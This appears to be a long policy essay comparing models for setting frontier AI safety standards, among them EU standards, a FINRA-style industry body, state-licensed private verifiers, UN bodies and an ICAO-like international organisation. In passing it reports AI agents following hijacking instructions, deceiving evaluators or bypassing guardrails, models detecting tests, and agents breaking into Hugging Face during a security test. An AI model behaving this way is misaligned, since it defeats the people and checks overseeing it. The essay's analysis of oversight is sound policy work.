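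Groups that represent the public can also take part. The consumer organisation ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The Commission requires CEN and CENELEC to report every three months on how they have included small companies and civil society groups. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, so citizens have a better chance of reading them without buying them. But if JTC 21 uses the emergency measure, a group that spots a gap at the enquiry stage may have to wait until the next edition for a fix.

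The Act calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't give a number. If the standard doesn't give one either, each company will choose its own, and companies have even less claim to represent the public than a committee does. It would be better for JTC 21 to define the measurements and for elected lawmakers to set limits on the most sensitive ones, such as differences between ethnic groups. Lawmakers would then have to vote on more technical questions than they usually like to.

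### Guidance in the United States, compulsory standards in China

In *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, Du (2025) compared official documents from 2017 to 2024 and described the American approach as market-led and reliant on voluntary frameworks. NIST fits this description. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, advises organisations on how to identify, measure and manage risks, but NIST cannot punish a company that ignores it. NIST can, however, revise its guidance without waiting for Congress.

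NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. A buyer choosing an agent to pay invoices would learn more from this than from a certificate of good management. But a bad result carries no penalty, and because CAISI is a government agency comparing its own country's companies with foreign rivals, it needs to publish its methods if others are to trust it. CAISI could test DeepSeek's model because anyone can download it, but testing an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation, and a developer that expects to do badly can refuse.

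China has both compulsory and recommended national standards. Since September 2025, a compulsory standard has governed the labelling of AI-generated content. A company whose service generates images, for instance, must add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The company may not substitute its own method, although it could under a European harmonised standard.

Du found that binding legislation made up 37.9 per cent of the regulatory approaches mentioned in the Chinese documents. This figure measures what officials wrote about, not how well companies complied. China has made less of its AI rules compulsory than the figure might suggest. Its detailed safety requirements for chatbots began as a technical document in 2024, and the national standard that followed is only recommended. Companies still have a strong reason to follow such requirements, because they must register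 public chatbots with the authorities.

The 2024 document required a company to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. These numerical limits are much more definite than "appropriate". But unacceptable content included incitement to overthrow the state or the socialist system, so a chatbot also had to comply with political censorship to pass. When a government attaches consequences to a standard, it makes companies do what it wants, and this protects the public only if the government wants that protection.

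### Australia's plan

Australia intends to move from voluntary guidance to law. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Australian Standards for AI, a national framework covering subjects from energy to copyright, according to Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia’s AI Future* (2026). On 10 November, after the OpenAI breach, his government said it would use these standards to legislate protections for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

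The law firm Piper Alderman sets out the proposed duties in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Companies that want to operate in Australia would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- report incidents to the government rapidly
- publish their safety and security frameworks
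- adapt as standards and rules change

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise.

None of this is law yet. The government was still writing the legislation in November, according to *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026). It had not said when the duties would start, which companies they would cover, how large the penalties would be or how quickly a company must report an incident. It also accepted the recommendations of an official review of the breach, including one to consider a new crime for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm.

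Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) covers 46 later recommendations from a parliamentary committee, which do not change the law either. The committee wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with "employee-like access". Companies that train their models abroad might meet this requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Without such an arrangement, Australian officials would struggle to examine a model in California before its release.

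The committee also tried to resolve a conflict between punishing companies and learning from their incidents. If a regulator can use a company's own incident report to fine it, the company has a reason to report late or say little. The committee proposed that regulators be barred from using certain information in compulsory reports to impose penalties, but remain free to investigate independently and punish any wrongdoing they find. This seems sensible, though lawyers may argue at length about whether a regulator would have found the evidence without the report. The government has agreed only to explore protections of this kind.

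The proposed standards are legal duties, not technical standards like those of ISO or CEN. A duty to allow independent evaluation gives the evaluator access to the model, but does not specify how to test the model or what counts as a pass. Parliament would at least have approved the duties, which partly answers the objection about unelected committees, but the government has not said who would write the tests.

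A government that writes standards into law will also need people who can apply them. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set capability requirements for those who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Few governments can assume they have these skills, since technical evaluation was a weaker area in most of the countries that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed. A regulator without skilled staff would have to rely on tests and evidence from the companies it supervises.

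## Standards bodies run by industry, with or without state approval

If regulators have to rely on the companies' own tests, the companies could write the standards too. They have the unreleased models that testers would need, and they employ many of the people who know how to test them. They can also rewrite a test in weeks, whereas ISO and IEC allow a project three years and the European committee has missed two deadlines.

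Supporters of this option also argue that governments have not acted, which is partly true in the United States. Tam's *United States* described federal policy in November 2026 as largely voluntary and led by industry, and Congress had not passed any of the bills that would change it. But California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Federal officials have also intervened. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that fears about cyberattacks forced them to improvise regulation twice in the summer of 2026, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

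A company that faces improvised decisions has good reason to want a written standard, but this does not show that companies should write it. Their advantage in staff and money does not show it either, because Congress could charge AI companies fees and use the money to hire testers. Drug companies already pay fees that cover much of the cost of reviewing their drugs at the US Food and Drug Administration. The companies' advantage in speed is harder to match, because a few companies can start as soon as they agree, while Congress would first have to pass a law.

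### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, published the best-known plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026. He called for a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. The federal government would oversee the body, but industry would probably provide most of the money for experts and for the computing power that large tests need. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download.

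The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold. A model that reached the threshold would count as frontier AI, and its maker as a "Frontier Lab". The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test such models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. It would test agents for signs of deception and for attempts to bypass their safety guardrails. It might revise the tests every three months. The companies would help design the first tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret.

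At first the companies would share their models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had proved effective, models from any country would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger seemed serious enough. Models below the threshold would be exempt.

The voluntary stage is the weakest part of the plan. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that handed over its model the day before release might still comply. A company can also decline to take part. The law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, although it had usually given such access over the previous two years. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory.

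The plan had powerful support. Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, rival companies and European officials, and hoped to have the body working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted outside testing and a US-led body that could limit access to dangerous models. A week after the plan was published, Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reported that support was building. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was by then reviewing a FINRA-based proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop.

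### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for Wall Street, watches the markets daily for manipulation and insider trading, licenses individuals and resolves disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, and to join FINRA. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. A firm it expels can no longer do business with the public as a broker.

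Brokers must pass FINRA's qualifying exams before they can work. FINRA also inspects member firms and can fine, suspend or expel them for breaches. It can permanently bar a broker who refuses to hand over records. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation for failures that included giving customers false information.

The SEC supervises FINRA. It must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, usually after public comment, and it inspects FINRA's work. A firm that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

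### Brokers and AI companies

Firms obey FINRA because a law makes them join. No law would make an AI company join Hassabis's body during the voluntary stage, so the body could do little to a company that ignored it. The compulsory stage would fix this, but it would probably require a law from Congress, whose slowness was one of the reasons for turning to industry.

The SEC already existed when FINRA's predecessor registered with it in 1939, so a public authority could overrule the brokers' organisation from the start. AI has no equivalent authority, since CAISI has no power to punish. Congress or the president would have to give CAISI or another agency the power to approve the new body's rules and hear appeals.

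The two industries also differ in size. FINRA can expel one of its 3,000 members and lose little of its fee income. If three AI companies paid for most of the new body, any one of them could seriously damage it by leaving. A fixed levy that companies had to pay even if they disliked the results would protect the body better than voluntary contributions.

The inspectors would also look for different things. FINRA mostly checks past conduct that has left a record, such as whether a broker recommended an unsuitable investment. Hassabis's body would have to predict what a new model might do when millions of people use it. It would also decide whether a product could go on sale, which makes it more like the drug regulator than FINRA. FINRA shows how an industry could pay for its own supervision, but it provides little evidence that anyone can do the testing.

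FINRA's fines would also be a poor guide, because a $70 million penalty would mean little to a company that spends billions on computing. The sanction in Hassabis's plan, keeping the model off the American market, is more frightening.

The most instructive case from FINRA's history may be its failure to catch Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme. FINRA and its predecessor repeatedly inspected his brokerage without uncovering the fraud. FINRA said in its defence that Madoff had run the scheme through an advisory business outside its jurisdiction. A body that tests AI models shortly before release could similarly miss harm that occurs earlier. During a security test in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A check before release could have come too late to prevent this. A standards body would therefore need rules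 for how companies train and test their models, but Hassabis would only encourage good practice in these areas, such as strong internal security.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

By September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were working on a standards body of their own, though public statements establish little else about it. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, according to Geo News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Three days earlier Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay calling for slower AI development. Hassabis welcomed the essay and linked it to his own plan, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

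The proposed body's name, timetable and intended functions come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. Its first article, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, reported that the talks had begun before Amodei's essay. On 24 September its *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies intended to go ahead "without government oversight" and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) repeated the story but noted that her publication had not verified it.

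The fullest second-hand account is 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, from a Chinese financial news site. On this account SAFA would:

- support testing by outside parties before a model's release
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- specify how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- accredit independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to supplement those resources. Nobody had settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work. If SAFA's tests were stricter, a model might pass the government's test but fail the industry's, and a company could then choose which result to advertise.

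SAFA would differ from Hassabis's original proposal in the feature that makes FINRA credible, its public supervisor. The table compares the three.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as unnamed sources describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nearly all firms that trade securities for the public | Makers of frontier models, at first voluntarily | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; other membership undecided |
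| Public supervisor | The SEC | The federal government | None |
| Main work | Rules, inspections, exams and market surveillance | Tests before release | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, no release in the US | Not public |

The companies had first wanted federal oversight. According to 李, the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the process stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, both opponents of new AI regulation, spoke out. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. According to Stan, the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both accounts may be correct, and they suggest that a supervisor could still come later. SAFA would then be the first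 stage of a system like FINRA rather than a substitute for one.

The working group discussed Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden, for senior posts at SAFA. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached both, while 李 cautions that they had not yet contacted everyone on the list. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. SAFA's independence would depend less on who holds these posts than on whether the founders could dismiss the chief executive or stop paying after a bad test result. The companies have not published rules on either.

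Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards could cover them later if their models become capable enough. No launch had been publicly reported by 4 December 2026, less than a month before the earlier of the two target dates.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the White House Accord

The industry already has a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes technical advice, and its members exchange information about threats and weaknesses in their models. It cannot fine a member or delay a release. According to 李, the founders of SAFA want a body with more power to implement its standards and a direct role in testing. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that such bodies solve the problem,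 and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new institution.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, relies on each company's promise to control itself instead of creating a common body. The signatories are Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models. The promises were vague until the companies met administration officials on 3 December and set some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists these dates from a White House statement.

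| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will introduce internal controls, including controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

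The Accord covers at least one danger better than a pre-release test would. Its controls on which systems a model can enter would apply during training and testing, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Accord also includes Meta, whose chief executive rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products.

But each company chooses its own auditor, and the Accord is voluntary. The December deadline may also come before any common rules for auditors exist. SAFA is supposed to accredit auditors, but companies could hire theirs before it opens. An auditor who starts in January may therefore have to decide alone what "model safety" means and which records to ask for, while working for the company being audited. Publishing the auditors' methods would let outsiders compare them, even before anyone agreed on a standard.

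### Private verifiers that the state approves

Governments could use private expertise without letting AI companies supervise themselves. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call their version of this idea "regulatory markets". The government would set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators. Every AI company would have to hire one of them and follow its rules. The regulators would compete to find better or cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes.

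Suppose a government decides that AI agents may pay no more than one forged invoice in 100,000. One private regulator might test each agent on thousands of fake invoices before release, while another might monitor live payments and freeze any agent that behaves oddly. The government would not need to know in advance which method was better. If the first regulator's customers kept paying forged invoices, the government would see this in the fraud figures and could revoke that regulator's licence.

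The example works because forged invoices are common enough to count. A frontier model might cause a disaster only once in twenty years, and until it did, a careless regulator would have the same clean record as a careful one. The government would therefore have to judge the regulators' methods, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped to get from them.

Companies would also have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on government oversight to prevent this. A government could go further and assign regulators to companies. That would remove some of the competition that was supposed to improve regulatory methods, but it may be the better choice for frontier AI, where a private regulator would have so few customers that losing one could ruin it.

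California lawmakers considered a version of this idea in SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The bill would have let the state's attorney general approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers of certified models would have gained a defence against lawsuits for personal injury or property damage, a much stronger reward than a technical standard usually brings. People harmed by a certified model might have recovered nothing from the developer, even if the certifier had missed a fault.

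A later version of SB 813 replaced these bodies with "independent verification organizations". The new name suggests a narrower job, since a verifier checks a company against rules, while a regulatory organisation may also write them. The 2025 text of a second California bill, AB 1405, would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. A register helps customers find out who an auditor is, but enrolment alone does not show that the auditor can find a dangerous fault. According to Fladgate, in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered faster work on independent oversight of AI companies and gave an expert group two months to recommend stronger safety laws.

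The idea has also reached Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that were under discussion in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Two of them, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations to test models. MONITOR would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards, which would give its verifiers more discretion over what counts as safe.

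The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Private verifiers might start sooner, because some already test models for the companies. A government could begin with them while it trained its own evaluators, as long as the law gave both groups the same access to models and records.

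### Smaller companies and open models

Large companies can often afford to comply with rules that would put small ones out of business. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for a month of tests and a compliance department, while a start-up may run out of money waiting. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails, but Geo News quotes him as saying the dispute is about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

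Hassabis's reply is that start-ups and universities would be exempt unless they built a frontier model. This removes most of the cost but creates a safety problem. He wants the body to update the threshold as AI improves. A model dangerous enough to test this year might therefore fall below the threshold two years later, when many more companies can build one, even though it would be just as able to help someone attack a hospital's computers. A threshold based on particular dangers would match the risk more closely, but over time it would cover more small developers. The body could charge them less or provide the test free.

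The exemption also does not answer Gomez's question about who writes the rules. A company outside SAFA's first round would escape its early evaluations but have no say in the standards that might later apply to it, which three established competitors would have written. Seats for open-source developers, which Hassabis proposed for his own body, would help. So would public comment and a supervisor that could reject a rule designed to keep rivals out, as the SEC can with FINRA.

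A company that runs its model on its own computers can correct a fault after release or switch the model off, but a developer that publishes a model for download cannot do this to copies on other people's machines. A safety body might therefore reasonably demand stricter tests for open models, although this would also help companies that sell access to closed ones, a difficulty that seats on a board cannot solve. The body could defend the stricter tests by publishing the evidence for each extra requirement and dropping any that revealed no faults.

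Some open models also come from China. Hassabis would apply the tests to foreign models, but ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out that it is unclear why Chinese companies would heed an American body. Losing access to the US market would hurt a company that sells a chatbot there more than one that gives its model away, and it would not stop Americans from downloading the free model from a foreign site.

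### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree on how to run their businesses may break US antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Common standards are usually lawful because they can help buyers, for instance by making products easier to compare. The legal risk grows when an agreement goes beyond how to measure products and limits what companies may sell or when they may sell it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could probably agree lawfully on how to count the hidden instructions that an agent obeys. Agreeing to delay their next models by six months would be riskier because it would restrict supply, even if their real motive was safety.

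Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the leading companies could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", or building barriers against competitors, according to Fladgate. If 李's sources are right that the White House told the companies to agree among themselves, they have received contradictory messages.

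Ferguson's suspicion has some basis in the history of standards. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of an American fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the association's electrical code. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the steel company behind the vote was not immune from an antitrust claim. Plastic conduit was the cheaper product, as open models often are today, and the steel makers also cited safety as a reason to exclude it.

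A 2004 US act gives some protection to standards organisations that are open, balanced and transparent and that decide by consensus. Courts must weigh the benefits of their standards against the harm, and a winning plaintiff may recover only actual damages instead of three times that amount. The act protects the organisation but not the companies that take part in it. SAFA might not qualify if three companies controlled it, so the legal advice, like the political advice, is to widen its membership and publish its procedures.

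Public supervision would reduce the antitrust risk further. American courts have allowed brokers' self-regulatory bodies to do things that would otherwise look like collusion, because the SEC can review those actions. Companies that went ahead without a supervisor could not use this argument. They could still, without a new law, ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it would challenge a planned agreement. A request covering test methods and incident reports would be much easier to grant than one covering a slowdown.

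Companies can also check each other on a smaller scale. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models for weaknesses. Each would give the other access and promise not to keep the other's data. Such an agreement requires no common standard and is less likely to shut out competitors. But it would cover only models already on sale, and each company would know that the rival it was testing would soon test it in return.

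## The United Nations as a setter of AI standards

Standards that a few American companies write for themselves would also affect people in countries with no AI industry, whose governments would have no say in them. Supporters of the United Nations (UN) argue that it alone can give every country a seat. According to the South African news site IT-Online, UN secretary-general António Guterres made this claim for the talks on AI governance that the UN opened in July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions of AI governance.

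The argument concerns safety as well as fairness. Between seven and nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. The Panel reports that machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in that language. Testing only in English would miss this mistake.

But a country gains little from a seat on a UN committee if it has no qualified person to fill it. Many countries are absent from the ISO/IEC committee because they lack experts and money, and a UN committee would face the same shortage.

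### Four jobs for the UN

People who want the UN to set AI standards may be asking it to assess evidence, hold talks, write technical standards or enforce them. The UN has a separate body for each of these jobs except enforcement.

| Job | Who does it for AI | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | A yearly report, and short briefs on urgent subjects |
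| Holding talks | Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Two days of discussion a year and a summary by the co-chairs |
| Writing technical standards | ITU, sometimes with ISO and IEC, which are not UN bodies | Voluntary standards |
| Enforcing standards | Nobody | Nothing |

The UN Security Council could in principle order states to follow a standard. But each of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto its decisions.

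### The Scientific Panel

The UN General Assembly created the Panel in August 2025 and limited it to non-military AI. The UN chose the Panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after an open call, and they serve in a personal capacity. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and 34 other countries have one each. The Panel summarises existing research, and its reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. It may therefore tell governments what scientists know about a test, but not which test to adopt.

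The Panel's preliminary report, from July 2026, describes AI safety testing as heavily dependent on trust. AI companies largely design the evaluations of their own models and set their own thresholds for danger. They also decide which test data government experts see, apart from some legally required disclosures. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess using rigorous common methods.

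The tests are also becoming less reliable, because models may have memorised the answers or detect that they are being tested. The Panel thinks evaluators should examine the whole system that people use, including its tools and surroundings, rather than the model alone. For example, they would test an agent that pays invoices with a realistic mailbox and bank account.

The Panel is more cautious about who should write common standards. It found no comparable evaluation standards across countries, and counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, which rarely include a measure of their own effectiveness. It lists the ISO/IEC committee and IEEE among the places where developers, governments and scientists already meet, but calls all such venues partial and ad hoc. That is harsh on the ISO/IEC committee, given its detailed rulebook. The Panel describes a permanent UN platform as "one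 promising option" that would complement the others. It also sees a role for the UN in coordinating safety standards for open models.

### Two days in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The General Assembly had asked the Dialogue to facilitate discussion, not to draft rules, as Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* explains.

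The UN had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society groups sent the largest share, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first.

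A government whose hospitals barely use AI may see a strict safety test as a burden it bears because of other countries' fears. Training would help it use AI and take part in writing the test. Offering standards without training would therefore probably disappoint many of the governments whose votes the UN's supporters count on.

Other contributors wanted different things. The Global South Alliance, a coalition of civil society groups, asked in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) for agreed "red lines" that would define unacceptable uses of AI. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, wanted industry to take part on an equal footing with governments.

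The Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary afterwards. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging: AI holds great promise if governments weigh the risks; large gaps in computing power and skills require investment; human rights, and children especially, need protection; and no government or company can govern AI alone. Almost nobody could object to these points, and none of them sets a test, threshold or deadline.

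In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, participants complained that governments and other groups had few chances to talk directly, and that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented. These complaints are awkward for the Dialogue because inclusion is supposed to be its main advantage. It will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Meeting for two days a year gives governments enough time to compare priorities, but not to write a standard.

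### ITU and its partners

ITU is the UN agency that writes technical standards for AI. It has 194 member states, and companies and universities can also join its work. It calls its standards Recommendations.

Study groups write the drafts. A routine technical text can pass by written consultation if nobody objects. A text with consequences for regulation goes to governments and is approved only if none of them opposes it. A common safety test for AI agents would probably need this kind of approval, so one determined government could block it. ISO and IEC, by contrast, can publish a standard even if up to a quarter of the votes are against it.

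Much of ITU's AI work relates to telecommunications. A 2019 Recommendation, for example, describes how machine learning fits into a mobile network. ITU has also worked with the World Health Organization on how to evaluate medical AI. This experience is useful, but little of it concerns the most capable general-purpose models.

ITU has cooperated formally with ISO and IEC since 2001, and the three share some well-known standards, including the video compression standard H.264. In December 2025 they held the International AI Standards Summit in Seoul, hosted by South Korea's standards agency. In a joint statement, they promised to consider the social effects of AI as well as technical questions, pay more attention to human rights, involve more kinds of people and help countries build expertise. The statement set no technical requirements. Its main value is that three organisations that might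 have written rival standards have promised to work together.

The AI Standards Exchange Database, launched in July 2025, is more immediately useful. This public catalogue lists AI standards from ITU, ISO, IEC and other bodies. Officials at Eswatini's new AI safety centre, for instance, could search it for an existing test method before designing their own. They would still have to decide which of several similar standards was best, and pay for any that ISO sells.

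ITU's members renewed their support for this work in November 2026 at a conference in Doha, where 179 states agreed by consensus to support the development of international AI standards, according to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026). The stated purpose was "more efficient, resilient" communications technology, which is much narrower than AI safety, so ITU could not easily treat the agreement as an instruction to test frontier models.

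### How aviation standards work

A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), already sets safety standards that nearly every country follows. It has 193 member states and makes rules on many subjects, including pilots' licences, aircraft airworthiness and air traffic control. Its authority comes from a treaty that governments negotiated in Chicago in 1944.

Suppose specialists think that every large passenger aircraft should have a new cockpit alarm. The standard would go through these steps:

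1. A panel of specialists drafts the text. The Air Navigation Commission, whose members are experts nominated by states but acting independently, reviews the draft and sends it to all member states for comment.
2. ICAO's Council, made up of 36 elected states, votes on the text. Adoption requires two thirds of the Council, or 24 votes.
3. Member states usually have about three months to object. The standard takes effect unless a majority, at least 97 of the 193, register their disapproval. Silence counts as acceptance.
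4. A state that cannot or will not comply must notify ICAO of how its own rules differ. If the standard amends an earlier one, the state has 60 days from adoption to do so. ICAO then informs the other members.

The whole process usually takes about two years. A state can legally file a difference without ICAO's permission. But other members are obliged to recognise its certificates and licences only if its requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. Other countries may refuse aircraft from a state that falls too far below those standards. The system also relies on states to report their differences honestly, but some file them late or not at all.

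ICAO has audited its members' safety systems since 1999. The auditors examine governments rather than airlines, checking whether each country has adequate aviation laws, enough trained inspectors and a working system for investigating accidents. ICAO publishes the results and can warn other members about a serious failing, though it cannot fine a country or ground its airlines.

In 2015 ICAO's auditors found that Thailand had not properly checked its airlines before certifying them. The audit carried no penalty, but Japan and South Korea responded by stopping Thai airlines from adding flights, and the US regulator lowered Thailand's safety rating. This pressure led Thailand to create a new aviation authority and recertify its international airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017.

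ICAO also complicates the argument for giving every country a seat. All members can comment on a draft, but only the 36 on the Council vote to adopt it, and the treaty requires the Council to include the countries most important in air transport. The other 157 can stop a standard only if a majority of all members disapproves. ICAO might not work so well if every member had a veto.

### An International AI Organization

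*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that borrows from ICAO. The organisation would certify countries, rather than companies or models, as meeting minimum standards for overseeing AI. Certified countries would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to uncertified countries, and the organisation could make both bans a condition of certification.

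Suppose two countries require every AI agent to pass a test for hidden instructions before release. One has inspectors who visit companies and check the results. The other has no inspectors, so the organisation refuses to certify that country. Agents built there could not be sold in certified countries, and the country's data centres might run short of chips. Its AI companies would then have good reason to ask their government to hire inspectors.

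The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, is the other common model for AI governance. The table compares all three.

| | ICAO | Proposed International AI Organization | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | A government's oversight of aviation | A government's oversight of AI | Nuclear material and the sites that hold it |
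| What it does about a failure | Publishes the finding | Refuses or withdraws certification | Reports the state to the Security Council |
| Who can punish the state | Other states, by restricting its airlines | Other states, by banning its AI products or withholding chips | The Security Council, unless a permanent member vetoes action |

Aviation is a good model for AI in several respects. An organisation that audits governments needs fewer inspectors than one that audits every company, and it does not have to see the companies' most valuable secrets. It can let a state openly depart from a standard without letting that state veto the standard for others. Access to foreign markets also matters to AI companies, as it does to airlines.

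A country can refuse to let an aircraft land, but it cannot easily keep out a model that anyone can download. Tracing AI through a supply chain would be even harder, because a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design part of a car.

The leading AI countries would also be hard to punish. Thailand's airlines needed Japanese and South Korean airports more than those countries needed Thai flights. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and if other countries refused to certify the United States, many would lose software their own businesses depend on. The United States, the strongest aviation power, convened the Chicago conference, so ICAO never had to force it to join.

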